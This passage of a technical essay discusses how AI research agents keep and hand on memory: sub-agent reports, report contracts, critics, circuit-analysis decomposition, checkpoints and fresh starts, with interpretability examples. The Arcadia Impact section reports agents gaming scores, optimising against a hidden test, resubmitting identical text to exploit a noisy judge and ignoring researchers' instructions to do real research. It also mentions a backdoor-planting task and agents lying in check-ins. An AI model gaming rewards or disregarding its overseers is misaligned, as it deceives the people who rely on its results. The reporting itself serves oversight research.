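Sub-agents without the history variable scored only about seven points higher on far recall than an agent with no memory. They also had to copy their instructions into each new sub-agent. Li and colleagues found that two instructions had disappeared after dozens of handoffs by the time the agent reached a final exam question near the end of the semester. One was to keep a record of the history, and the other warned that the exam was about fictional material from the lectures. The agent answered from its knowledge of the real world and got the question wrong.

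In one JAZ run, an agent reached the same question after 69 handoffs. It searched the history for the names in the question, found a lecture from 497 tasks earlier and chose the right answer. Letta's search tool did not support exact text matching, so it returned the question itself and lectures on protocols with similar names.

In StuLife, each agent hands everything to a single successor, whereas a lead agent in interpretability would often need to combine reports from several sub-agents. Li and colleagues' other experiment, on tasks with simulated phone apps, is closer to the interpretability case. A lead agent sent tasks to sub-agents, read parts of their histories and improved their instructions. It completed 74.2% of 417 tasks with JAZ and 71.1% when the sub-agents had to write out their own histories, a small difference compared with the variation between runs.

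An interpretability history suits this kind of search in one respect, because head numbers, feature numbers and file names are exact strings. In the landmark example, the lead agent could search both histories for the prompt file and find it in both. But it would have to think to check, and neither report would give it a reason to.

### Specifying what comes back

A lead agent can also state in advance what a report must contain. Piriyakulkij and colleagues studied this with skill packages, folders of instructions and scripts for a particular kind of task. An agent can load a package into its own context and follow the instructions, or start a sub-agent that follows them and returns only the result.

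SkillsBench, a set of 87 long tasks, comes with skill packages written by people, which rarely specify what input a skill needs or what output it should produce. For every model tested, loading the instructions from these packages into one context worked at least as well as using sub-agents. Piriyakulkij and colleagues then generated new packages for 64 of the tasks, with step-by-step procedures and explicit requirements for inputs and outputs. In one, the sub-agent must turn a security scanner's report into a list of records with eight named fields, including the software package, its version and the severity of the problem. With the new packages, sub-agents did better than a single context, and smaller models gained the most.

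Using sub-agents also shortened the longest context in a run on more than 80% of tasks with GPT-5.3 Codex and Kimi K2.6. But the total number of tokens rose substantially because the lead agent had to repeat information it already held.

The new packages differed from the old ones in other ways besides their contracts, so the experiment can't show how much the contracts contributed. Piriyakulkij and colleagues also derived the packages from successful runs on the same tasks. An investigator looking for an unknown mechanism has no successful run to copy and may not know in advance which outputs will matter.

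A contract for any patching experiment could still usefully require the prompt file, the number of pairs, the effect on each pair, a control and the path to the raw data. In the landmark example, the lead agent would have received the same file name twice and 48 pairs with an effect of zero. This leaves open which parts of an investigation are separate enough for such contracts.

### A critic that can open the evidence

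*Managing context in long-run agentic applications*, an April 2026 engineering post from Slack, describes how the company divides its security investigations among agents: a director that plans the investigation, experts that search different data sources, and a critic that reviews their findings. One investigation can take hundreds of model calls and produce megabytes of output.

In Slack's system, every agent reads a journal in which the director records its decisions, observations, hypotheses and open questions. The critic adds a scored review of the findings, a timeline of the events it considers credible, and a list of up to three important gaps in the evidence for the director to pursue. No agent receives an earlier agent's message history. Slack argues, without offering an experiment, that passing on the full history could be harmful even with an unlimited context window, because too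 much shared information encourages confirmation bias. That is a reason for caution with JAZ, where a sub-agent that reads the whole history could pick up its predecessor's fixation as well as its findings.

Experts must cite the tool calls behind each finding. The critic starts from a summary, which keeps its context short, but it can open any cited call to see the arguments and output. This addresses the problem Trehan and Chopra had with evaluators that trusted the coding agent's reports.

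Of the 170,000 findings, the critic rated 37.7% as trustworthy, 25.4% as highly plausible, 11.1% as plausible and 25.8% as speculative or misguided. If these ratings are roughly right, a director that accepted every report would build on weak or unsupported findings about a quarter of the time. But the critic is itself a language model, though a stronger one than the experts use, and Slack does not compare its ratings with human analysts' judgements.

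Slack's published example includes a small real case of this problem. An alert went off when a developer installed a package, and the director wrote in its journal that all four experts agreed it was a false alarm. In its timeline, the critic reached the same verdict but noted that one expert had used the wrong field name and searched the wrong path, which made that expert's agreement weaker as independent confirmation. The verdict still had good evidence behind it, because another expert had retrieved 6,046 events from the session.

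The critic found the error because it looked at how the analyst had searched. In the landmark example, a critic that opened the two sub-agents' tool calls would see `landmarks_v1.json` in both. But Slack gives its highest score only to findings with several sources and no contradictory evidence, so a critic that skipped this check might rate the claim about head 17.2 higher because two sub-agents had reported it.

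## Which parts of an investigation can be done separately?

A contract for a sub-agent's report helps only if the sub-agent can answer its question without the other sub-agents' results. This is possible for some interpretability questions, such as which texts activate an SAE feature, because the answer depends only on the target model and the texts. But whether an attention head matters can depend on what the other heads do, so an agent that studies the head alone may measure it correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion.

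### One component at a time

The circuit-analysis agent that Haklay and colleagues built studied each component separately. In each run, Claude Opus 4.1 investigated one head or MLP, starting from 20 task prompts and some initial readings, without any results from the runs on other components. It then wrote a description of one to three sentences and a summary of the evidence.

A separate call to the same model then grouped the components by function. This call received only the final descriptions and the evidence cited in them, and it could not run new experiments. Its prompt required it to put every component in a group, even if two descriptions were too vague to compare.

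The tasks came from circuits that human researchers had already analysed and grouped. The "Mary and John" task is technically called "indirect object identification".

| Task | What the target model must do | Target model | Components | Groups found by researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | Name the recipient of a gift | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Indirect object identification | Name the recipient of a gift | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
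| Greater-than | Choose an end year later than the start year | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
| Acronyms | Write the last letter of an acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Coloured objects | Recall the colour of an object in a list | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking | Recall which object is in which box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

Haklay and colleagues analysed each component three times and grouped each set of descriptions five times. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, averaging 14.2 calls over 4.5 rounds per component.

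For comparison, Claude Opus 4.1 received a fixed set of results from ten prompts and described each component in a single pass. GPT-5 then matched the descriptions from both systems to the published ones. The agent did about as well as this one-pass baseline.

The extra experiments may have added little, but the test could also have failed to measure what they added. GPT-5 only picked the closest of two to seven published descriptions, so a more precise account of a head would not have raised the score. Both systems could also have scored higher because Claude Opus 4.1 had memorised at least one of the circuits.

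### Do the groups hold together?

Haklay and colleagues also tested the groups without relying on the published descriptions. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the target model's predictions. They swapped the weights that decide where a head looks (KQ) separately from the weights that decide what it writes (OV), and defined the distance between two heads as

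dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the next-token probabilities move after a swap. They calculated this for every pair of heads on 40 examples per task.

A silhouette score then shows how well a grouping fits these distances. For one head it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the head's average distance to the rest of its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives the average over all heads in a circuit. It leaves out the greater-than task, for which Haklay and colleagues report no score.

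| Task | Random groups | Agent, average | One-pass baseline, average | Researchers' groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| Indirect object identification, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.17 |

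The agent's groups were always better than random ones. On the coloured-objects circuit they were about as coherent as the researchers' groups, but on the 64-head entity-tracking circuit they were only about a quarter of the way from random groups to the researchers'.

A loss at the grouping step would explain such a gap. Each description came from a run that covered only one head, so the run had no information about which details would distinguish that head from its neighbours. The grouping model then had to determine whether two heads do the same thing from the wording of their descriptions, without access to the swap distances that a program had calculated for all pairs.

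The gap could also have arisen earlier, if the descriptions were wrong. On entity tracking, the one-pass descriptions led to slightly better groups than the agent's descriptions did, so 14 tool calls per head did not help. This could be because the grouping step was the bottleneck or because both sets of descriptions were equally poor. The scores also varied a lot between runs. On the acronym task, the agent's best grouping scored 0.30, well above the researchers' 0.16.

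To find the cause, someone could give the grouping model the researchers' own description of each head. If the groups became as coherent as the published ones, the problem was in the agent's descriptions, but if they stayed incoherent, it was in the grouping. Letting the grouping model run its own swaps would probably improve the groups, but the silhouette score would no longer be an independent check.

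### Pieces that separate well

Single SAE features are the easiest parts to investigate separately because an agent can test an explanation of one feature on that feature alone. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ran 1,960 such analyses with three models. For each feature, an agent refined a first description up to four times, and a program ranked all the versions. A refined version came first for 83.3% of features with Claude 4 Sonnet and 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

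These rates do not show that refinement helped, because with four refined versions and one original, a refined version would come first 80% of the time if all five were equally good. The runs show that the analyses can be done separately, since none had to wait for another.

Single heads are also well suited to separate study when their effect is visible from outside. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built an agent called HyVE that works through a circuit one component at a time and then summarises the whole circuit. They tested it on 84 small artificial circuits whose workings are known from the programs behind them, which makes memorised answers less of a concern. With the three strongest models, HyVE identified the general role of 74% to 79% of components and the overall task of 63% to 83% of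 circuits.

The circuits had fewer than two components on average, so there was little to combine. The overall task was also sometimes obvious from the example inputs and outputs. When Khan and colleagues ran Claude Code on 31 of the circuits, it worked out the task in four cases without loading the target model.

HyVE's test on Llama-3-8B was harder, using a circuit that adds three numbers, has ten components and includes backup heads. Human raters judged eight of Claude Sonnet 4.6's ten descriptions correct and two partly correct, including those of components whose removal changes little. Gemini 3.1 Pro got only one right, mostly because it mistook components that merely carried the answer for causes of it. So an agent can sometimes recognise a redundant component while studying it alone, but it needs another experiment to learn what that component does when the main route fails.

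Hypotheses about the same component can be tested separately when one test's result doesn't affect how to run the others. For head 9.9, the agent could test other verbs, reversed names and a third person in any order. Haklay and colleagues' averages imply about three calls per round, so an agent could run roughly three experiments in parallel before it had to read the results.

### Two heads that look unimportant alone

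In this invented example, a target model completes the sentence "The Colosseum is in". Heads 12.3 and 13.8 both write "Italy" at the last position, and the signal from either one is enough for the rest of the model. The margin is the score for "Italy" minus the score for "Spain".

| Heads removed | Margin | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | |
| 12.3 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| 13.8 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.4 | 2.6 |

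A lead agent assigns each head to a different sub-agent. Each sub-agent measures a drop of 0.1 and reports that its head has almost no effect. The lead agent adds the two drops, expects a combined drop of 0.2 at most, and removes both heads from its account of the circuit.

The size of the mistake is the interaction between the heads:

I = d(both) − d(12.3) − d(13.8) = 2.6 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 2.4

If I is close to zero, the lead agent can safely add the separate results. Here, I is 12 times as large as their sum.

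Better memory would not have prevented this. Nobody removed both heads at once, so the sub-agents' histories contain no evidence of the problem, unlike the history in the landmark example.

An agent that sees a drop near zero may not consider that another head might have taken over. Haklay and colleagues gave their agent patching instructions that list only two explanations for a result of zero: the component has no influence, or the original and replacement prompts carry the same information.

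A sub-agent can detect some of these cases by reversing the test, starting with a prompt on which the model fails and restoring the correct output of one head at a time. In the Colosseum example, restoring either head would bring back most of the margin. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends this direction when either of two components is enough. If both are needed, restoring one does nothing, and removal is the better test. An agent that can study only one head should therefore run both tests.

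### Compensation in a real circuit

The "Mary and John" circuit in GPT-2 small has backups of this kind. Three name-mover heads, including 9.9, copy the correct name to the end of the sentence. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the margin between the two names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate for most of the loss. Removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

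Haklay and colleagues included none of these eight backups among their 18 heads, so their agent never had to explain the components that are hardest to study alone. The backups may also be part of why disabling head 9.9 had only a modest effect in the agent's experiments.

A backup that stays dormant until the main heads fail is harder to find than either head in the Colosseum example. Gong and colleagues prove that measuring single components in the intact model can give identical results for a dormant backup and a component with no function. Restoring the backup's normal output on a failing prompt wouldn't reveal it either, because that output contains nothing useful.

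Their method measures each head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set S of main heads:

growth(u) = effect of u without S − effect of u with S

In the Colosseum example, the effect of head 13.8 grows from 0.1 to 2.5 when head 12.3 is missing. In GPT-2 small, this method ranked a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the method works only when the right set is removed.

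That limits how an agent can divide the work. If 144 sub-agents each studied one of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at the same time, none of them could run this test, because nobody would yet know which heads to remove. Once an agent has identified the three main heads, it can divide the other 141 among any number of sub-agents.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups switch on at all. They changed the signal in a model's main components gradually, from its normal strength (λ = 1) through zero to fully reversed (λ = −1), while the model judged whether statements were true. The contribution of another component r followed a straight line:

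E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

A component that switched on would have stayed level and then jumped. Of the 81 components tested in four models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the main signal. On this account, these components oppose the main signal all along, and removing it only ends their opposition.

Gong and colleagues would still be right that one measurement per component is not enough, but the newer account suggests an easier way to decide which components belong together. Ahmad and colleagues could partly predict the strength of the coupling from the weights alone, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. An agent could calculate this prediction before dividing the work and give strongly coupled components to the same sub-agent. However, the prediction is rough, and it tracked a component's ordinary effect about as well as its coupling, so it might mainly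 identify important components rather than strongly coupled ones.

Separate results can also overstate what components do together. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested all 15 pairs of six heads in a model that classifies sprays of particles from collisions. For two heads in the first layer, the drops from removing each one separately added up to 2.24, but removing both together caused a drop of only 0.73. Pairs that combined a head from this layer with one from a group in the next layer were roughly independent, so separate agents could have studied the heads in those pairs.

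Testing pairs is practical for a small circuit, but larger combinations soon become too numerous. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) tested all 1,024 combinations of ten heads from the "Mary and John" circuit. The same approach would require testing 262,144 combinations for 18 heads and about 18 billion billion for 64. An agent therefore has to choose which combinations to test, and it needs earlier results to do so.

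### Mechanisms spread over many heads

Some heads are hard to explain alone because another head uses their output. In the published account of entity tracking, one group of heads gathers information about each box. A later group uses this to find the position of the correct box, another passes the position on, and a final group fetches the object. Haklay and colleagues' logit lens can show the final group promoting the word for the object, such as "apple", but a head that passes on a position doesn't promote any particular word. None of the agent's tools measures what one head sends to another.

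An agent could still describe where such a head attends and how the answer changes when the head fails, but it has to study the sender and the receiver together to learn what the signal means. It would therefore be sensible to divide the work on this circuit by assigning each sub-agent a link between groups of heads instead of a single head. The lead agent would first need a rough map of the groups, so a first pass over single heads would still have to come before this division.

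Other behaviours have no small set of important heads to divide among sub-agents. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), removed the ten strongest heads together and found that they accounted for only 1.6% to 4.4% of the full layer's effect. If ten sub-agents each studied one of those heads, each could accurately report a tiny effect, but their combined reports would still leave nearly all of the behaviour unexplained.

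### Choosing the next piece as results arrive

If earlier results determine how to divide the investigation, a lead agent can't write the full list of assignments at the start. Goodfire researchers argue more broadly that the most ambitious research questions "cannot be reduced to a checklist of steps", or even given a stopping condition in advance. An agent should follow surprising leads and drop unproductive ones, and it is hard to specify in advance how to balance the two.

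HyVE tries at most three hypotheses per component, then keeps the last one as a tentative explanation and moves on. Because this procedure is fixed, if work on the tenth component reveals what the second one does, HyVE can't go back and test that.

Goodfire also answers the objection in the same post. After a successful first experiment, its researchers often have a model propose follow-ups, which can usually run in parallel. They also find that research questions depend on each other less tightly than engineering tasks do. Goodfire offers no measurements for either claim, and the second is about whole questions. The parts of a single question can still depend on each other very tightly, as two heads in the same circuit can. Still, the reply shows that an investigation can be divided without a complete plan, as long as somebody chooses the next pieces after reading the latest results.

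For the "Mary and John" circuit, an agent could work in rounds:

1. Remove each of the 144 heads separately and record the effect.
2. Use those results, along with attention patterns and the logit lens, to choose a likely set of main heads.
3. Remove that set and measure the other heads again.
4. Explain the heads whose effect has grown, and test them in pairs where their roles seem to overlap.

The measurements within the first and third rounds are independent of each other, and a script could run them without an agent. The choices made between rounds depend on results from the whole circuit, so the agent making them needs all of those results in a compact form. The end of a round is also a natural point to save the work.

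A wrong choice in the second round would affect everything after it, so the agent should record which heads it removed and which it left in place for every measurement. In the Colosseum example, the report "head 12.3 has no effect" gives the lead agent no reason to investigate further. The lead agent would have known which experiment was missing if the report had been "head 12.3 has almost no effect while head 13.8 is intact".

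## What does restarting an investigation require, and when does a fresh start help?

The report "head 12.3 has almost no effect while head 13.8 is intact" helps a later session only if that session can test head 12.3 with head 13.8 disabled. That test requires the same prompts, the same copy of the target model and working code. A checkpoint saves all three so that the investigation can resume after a crash, a full context window or a deliberate stop.

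After a crash, a harness that has stored the full history should reload it so the agent can continue where it left off. In a fresh start, the agent begins with an empty context window and has only the notes and files. A fresh start can make sense even without a crash, if the history is misleading the agent.

### What a checkpoint has to hold

| Part | What to save | What can go wrong without it |
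|---|---|---|
| Question | The original wording, with rules such as a required control | The new session answers an easier question |
| Evidence record | Claims with links to raw results, including failed alternatives | The agent repeats tests or trusts an unchecked claim |
| Code and packages | The exact version of the code and of every package | The same call gives different numbers after an update |
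| Target-model weights | Model name, revision and number format, and the same for any SAE | Feature 71204 is a different feature in another SAE |
| Prompt sets | The files themselves | New prompts change the effect, and nobody can tell why |
| Random seeds | One for every random choice, such as the heads in a control | The agent compares new results with a different control |
| Cached activations | The file, or the code that regenerates it | The agent spends hours recomputing them, or loads those of the wrong layer |
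| Running jobs | Job number, machine, start time and output path | The agent starts a job twice or runs out of GPU memory |
| Next planned test | The test, and the result that would count against the claim | The agent moves the threshold after seeing the data |

Most of these take up little space, but cached activations can be huge. If the target model's state has 4,000 two-byte numbers per token, a million tokens of text produce 8 gigabytes of activations for one layer and 320 gigabytes for 40 layers. It may take fewer resources to save the prompts and code and compute the activations again.

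The note's entry for running jobs goes out of date when a job finishes or crashes while no agent is watching. Notebook servers can make this more likely. With Datalayer's *Jupyter MCP Server*, which lets agents run notebooks, a long computation continues after the agent's session ends. An agent starting a new session should therefore check the machine as well as the note. The research agent that crashed its own training run by forgetting an inference job failed to make this check even within a single run.

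Even with all nine parts in place, different hardware can change the results slightly. An agent can test the setup by repeating one old measurement before doing anything new. If head 14.5 lowered the probability of the right country by 0.21 last week and by 0.09 today, something in the checkpoint is missing or wrong.

### Why a saved notebook does not bring back the session

A notebook's variables are in the memory of the kernel, the separate program that runs the code, and not in the notebook file. According to the documentation for Goodfire's *Scribe*, a server passes the agent's code to the kernel, then writes the code and the kernel's output (text, errors, images) to the notebook.

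Suppose one notebook cell loads the target model, a second stores activations in a variable called `acts`, and a third prints their mean, 18.6. If the kernel then stops, an agent that opens the notebook the next day can still read the mean, but it gets an error if it tries to compute the median of `acts`, because the variable no longer exists.

One remedy is to rerun the whole notebook. Glama's listing for a notebook tool, *start_session_resume_notebook*, describes a command that re-executes every cell to restore the kernel's state. This works only if the notebook runs correctly from top to bottom, which it may not do if the agent edited cells or ran them out of order. Rerunning also repeats side effects, such as appending the same results to a file twice or starting a second ten-hour job.

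A notebook is safer to restart if it keeps setup separate from experiments and saves results that take long to compute to files. A new session then runs only the setup cells and loads the saved results.

### How harnesses resume work

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares a coding agent's sessions to shifts worked by engineers who have no memory of the previous shift. In its harness, an initializer agent runs once to set up the project, and a coding agent then makes limited progress in each session and leaves material for the next. A conference write-up by AI Engineer (2026) lists what the initializer creates: a feature list, a progress file, a Git repository, a script that starts the development environment, and flags showing whether each feature passes its tests.

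The harness was a response to agents that tried to build a whole application at once. According to a passage from Anthropic reproduced in *Harness engineering guide*, some ran out of context in the middle of a feature, and the agent in the next session had to guess what had happened. Working on one feature at a time makes a session more likely to end with working code.

An interpretability project could borrow most of these files, but not the test flags, since research has no equivalent of a test suite.

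Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the company's hosted service for long-running agents. Instead of relying on the agent to write everything down, the service keeps an event log outside both the harness and the container (the isolated environment where the agent's code runs). If the harness crashes, a new one starts with `wake(sessionId)`, fetches the log and continues from the last event. If the container fails, the agent gets an error message and can request a new container. The agent can also read selected parts of the log, such as the events just before a particular action.

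Anthropic originally kept the log, harness and container together, so a failed container meant a lost session. It later separated them. The log now survives a container failure, but it records only events, so anything in the container's memory is lost. An interpretability agent that gets a new container would still have a record that it had cached activations and of what it had measured with them, but it would have to reload the target model and rebuild the cache.

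Other harnesses save different parts of the state. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* lets a later run reconnect to an existing environment or start a new workspace from a snapshot. OneDayAgent, Zheng and colleagues' assistant for everyday tasks, saves each subtask's answer and result files and discards the detailed history. If a final check finds a defect, the agent repairs the defective part instead of repeating every subtask.

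### The arithmetic of starting over

Suppose an investigation takes n steps, each step fails with probability f, and any failure sends the agent back to the beginning. Let E_n be the average number of steps it takes to finish. The agent first needs E_{n−1} steps to complete the first n − 1, then takes one more, and with probability f it has to start over:

E_n = E_{n−1} + 1 + f · E_n

With E_0 = 0, this gives

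E_n = ((1 − f)^(−n) − 1) / f

If each step has a 2% chance of failing and every failure means starting over, a 100-step investigation takes about 327 steps on average, including the failed attempts. Only 13% of attempts finish without a failure.

With a checkpoint every ten steps, a failure costs at most ten steps of work. Each block takes 11.2 steps on average, so the investigation takes about 112. If writing and reading the notes adds two steps per checkpoint, the total rises to 132. (It is 137 if those two steps can also fail.) The best interval depends on the cost of the notes:

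| Steps between checkpoints | Average steps without notes | Average steps with notes |
|---|---|---|
| No checkpoints | 327 | 327 |
| 50 | 175 | 179 |
| 20 | 124 | 134 |
| 10 | 112 | 132 |
| 5 | 106 | 146 |
| 1 | 102 | 302 |

Even one checkpoint halfway through nearly halves the number of steps. Saving after every step takes almost as long as never saving, because the agent spends two thirds of its time on notes. The 2% is an assumption, and the formula treats every failure as if it loses all work since the last checkpoint. Agents recover from most failed tool calls by trying again, so f should count only failures that lose that work, such as a crash or a bug that invalidates it.

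The formula also assumes that the agent notices every failure. Suppose it misses one in five, so that 0.4% of all steps contain an undetected error. The finished investigation consists of 100 steps that looked fine, and the chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − (1 − 0.004 / 0.984)^100 ≈ 33%

That figure is the same for every row of the table. Checkpoints reduce the work an investigation takes without making it more accurate. If the agent discovers at step 90 that step 35 was wrong, it needs the checkpoint from step 30, so it should keep old checkpoints instead of overwriting them.

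The formula doesn't account for details missing from the notes. It assumes the agent's failure rate is the same before and after a restart, which is true if the harness reloads the full history. After a fresh start, the agent knows only what the notes contain, so its failure rate may be higher for several steps, or lower if the old history was causing mistakes.

### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

A fresh start seems to have helped in one case from Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation that published accounts of three automated research projects in 2026. The agents did alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. They trained other models and wrote about AI safety, but did not study the inside of any network.

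A run typically used four to six Claude agents, lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions. Each submission was a pull request (a proposed change to a shared code repository) that included a hypothesis and a result. The harness scored it on a hidden test and put the score on a leaderboard. The agents could read each other's submissions and the comments on them.

In the synthetic concepts task, agents had to teach a model invented bundles of properties, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in a missing property from the others without becoming less coherent. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher thought the run had gone well. But in the logs, one agent had ended its own experiment to copy a competitor's. Another had stopped using the public test and optimised directly against the hidden one. A third had decided that the hidden test was mostly noise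 and made more than ten submissions in a row with nearly identical settings, hoping for a lucky score.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger. The agents had to install one that would survive further training. They reached the maximum score almost immediately, then made up harder tests and used them to find a method that worked. Arcadia Impact considers this by far the most successful of the runs, and thinks it went well because the agents could no longer improve their score. A repeat with one fewer agent went similarly.

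The agents' descriptions of their work grew hard to understand. Late in the run, one agent wrote in a title that a result "completes the keying x meta 2x2 to isolate meta's generalization contribution". Arcadia Impact reports this drift in every run. This is a serious problem for a fresh start, because an agent without the history may be as lost as a human reader. Defining each abbreviation in notes, and writing those notes early, would help.

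The agents had to write a one-sided blog post collecting evidence that Claude's opinions are taking over the AI safety community, and a language model scored it. After about 150 submissions, the text had barely changed. The agents had worked out that the judge's scores varied at random, so they resubmitted the same text until it got a high score. The researchers told them to do real research, but the agents kept trying to maximise the score, as originally instructed.

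Arcadia Impact repeated this project with Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Claude Fable 5, for 16 hours instead of six, and did not intervene. The agents again chased scores. One agent rebooted with a fresh context during the run, then stopped resubmitting rivals' work and began collecting data from an online forum for alignment research. When it lost first place on the leaderboard, it immediately returned to chasing scores.

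This evidence comes from one agent in one run. Other agents in the same run also returned to real research for a while, and Arcadia Impact does not attribute their change to a reboot, so this agent might have changed course without one. If the reboot did help, the relapse suggests that its benefit was limited. The reboot cleared the agent's history but left the leaderboard and the instruction to maximise the score in place.

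### Does a fresh start beat continuing?

To test properly whether a fresh start helps, someone would copy an agent's state partway through a task, let one copy continue with its history, and give the other only the notes. Several studies of other kinds of agents come close to this test.

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured what a fresh agent needs to know. They had Qwen3.6-27B work on 75 software problems and interrupted it at up to three points: after its first edit to the source code, after its first test result, and after its first edit following a failed test. This gave 181 unfinished or partly tested projects. Fresh agents running on three models then took over the same files with different amounts of information. The table shows the share of problems solved and the median number of events (actions and tool results).

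| Successor | Files only | Files and full log | Files and prose notes | Files and structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.4%, 99 | 52.5%, 41 | 51.4%, 53 | 50.8%, 55 |
| Gemma | 42.5%, 49 | 49.2%, 21 | 44.2%, 33 | 43.6%, 39 |
| Devstral | 34.3%, 175 | 49.2%, 73 | 43.6%, 123 | 44.8%, 125 |

Successor agents that had only the files spent much of their effort working out what the first agent had done. This problem was worst after a failed test, because the files don't show what failed or why the code changed. An interpretability agent would probably have more trouble, since its predecessor's measurements may not be in any file.

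For the Qwen successor, notes worked almost as well as the full log, with a difference of about two problems in 181. That is encouraging for fresh starts, but KC and Budathoki did not let the original agent continue. A successor that reads a log as a historical document, with a warning to verify it, may treat it differently than it would its own history. In 61 of the 181 cases, the code was already correct, so the successor only had to avoid breaking it.

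Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) found a clearer advantage for the full history in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*. They had six models take over 739 synthetic tasks from GPT-5. Some tasks required the model to remember a user's decisions, and others required it to avoid repeating a completed action. All six models scored higher with the full history than with a structured summary. GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 57.9% of tasks with the history and 52.1% with the summary. But the selection process favoured tasks that depend on earlier information, and the benchmark does not test whether a bad history can mislead an agent.

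OneDayAgent gives some evidence that a fresh start can help. Zheng and colleagues compared one continuous run per task with a version that split the task into subtasks, each starting without the detailed history of the previous one. Splitting raised the average score on 104 tasks from 0.771 to 0.804, and the number of tasks with a score of zero fell from nine to three. The split version also made 61% more tool calls, so the improvement may come from extra work or better planning rather than from the fresh starts.

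A fresh start should help most when the history is full of errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that, on simple tasks with many steps, models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. In its tests, Gemma3 12B kept going longer when it could see only its most recent turns. This works only if the task doesn't require information from earlier turns, and investigations usually require it. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect also disappears when models reason before they answer, as many current agents do.

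Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, offers a mathematical argument for clearing the context before a retry. In this model, the first attempt succeeds with probability p₀, and every attempt after a failure succeeds with a lower probability p₁, because the failed attempt is still in the context. The chance of success within K attempts is

P = p₀ + (1 − p₀)[1 − (1 − p₁)^(K−1)]

A coding agent called Verdent solved 76.1% of problems in one attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts were independent, it should have solved 98.6% within three. Yang attributes the difference to contaminated context and calculates that each retry after a failure had an 11.3% chance of success. But Yang chose that figure to match the 81.2%, so the match is not evidence that contamination caused the difference.

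Yang's other data suggest a different explanation. The coding agent USEagent started each attempt afresh and solved 33.2% of problems in one attempt. If every attempt had an independent 33.2% chance of solving each problem, five attempts would have solved 86.7%, but USEagent solved 49.5%. Contamination can't explain that gap, because no attempt carried over old context. Some problems are too hard for the agent however often it tries, and the same could be true of Verdent.

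The strongest practical case for fresh starts came from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic found that the model rushed to finish as it approached what it took to be its context limit. Compaction did not stop this, but clearing the context window and starting a new agent with structured notes did. Claude Opus 4.5 did not rush in this way, and Anthropic removed the resets, which it calls "dead weight" in its account of the hosted service.

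For an interpretability agent, a fresh start looks most promising when the evidence is saved in files and the agent has stopped making progress. The SPAR agent that rephrased an explanation 45 times without running another experiment is a good candidate. The new session should probably read the measurements before the old explanation, or it may fixate on the same explanation after reading the notes. If important results exist only in the session history, the agent should save them to files before restarting or continue the current session.

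### Asking before and after

Arcadia Impact found much of the misbehaviour in its runs through "check-ins". The researchers copy an agent's conversation partway through a run and ask the copy what it is working on and why. Only the copy sees the questions, so they don't affect the run. A judge model then compares the stated goal and the agent's behaviour with what the researcher wanted, and gives a score from 0 to 100. Researchers can also do check-ins after a run ends, using saved histories.

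The same method could measure what an agent loses at a context boundary, although Arcadia Impact has not used it for that. The harness would question one copy just before the boundary and another just after, then compare both answers with the raw results. Take the invented investigation of head 14.5, whose summary left out the test for copying:

| Question | Before | After | Raw results |
|---|---|---|---|
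| Which alternatives have you ruled out? | Copying of capitalised words | None | Copying of capitalised words |
| On which prompts does the effect hold? | Landmarks in Europe | Landmarks | Landmarks in Europe |
| How large is the effect? | 0.21 | "Important" | 0.21 |
| Which head did you test? | 14.5 | 14.5 | 14.5 |

The agent answered four questions correctly before the boundary and only one of them correctly after it, so it retained a quarter of those answers. If an answer had already been wrong before the boundary, the summary would not have caused the error.

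The questions need to be open-ended. An agent asked "Did you rule out copying?" learns that copying was a possibility and may guess the right answer. Arcadia Impact acknowledges that agents can also lie in a check-in. They can also answer correctly and then ignore the finding in their next experiment, so their answers are worth comparing with what they do next.

A harness could make that comparison if, instead of deleting both copies, it let them continue for the same number of steps, one with its full history and the other with only the notes. Two copies of the same agent can diverge by chance, so a convincing result would require many pairs, both from investigations that were going well and from ones that were stuck.

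## Do larger context windows and stronger models remove the problem?

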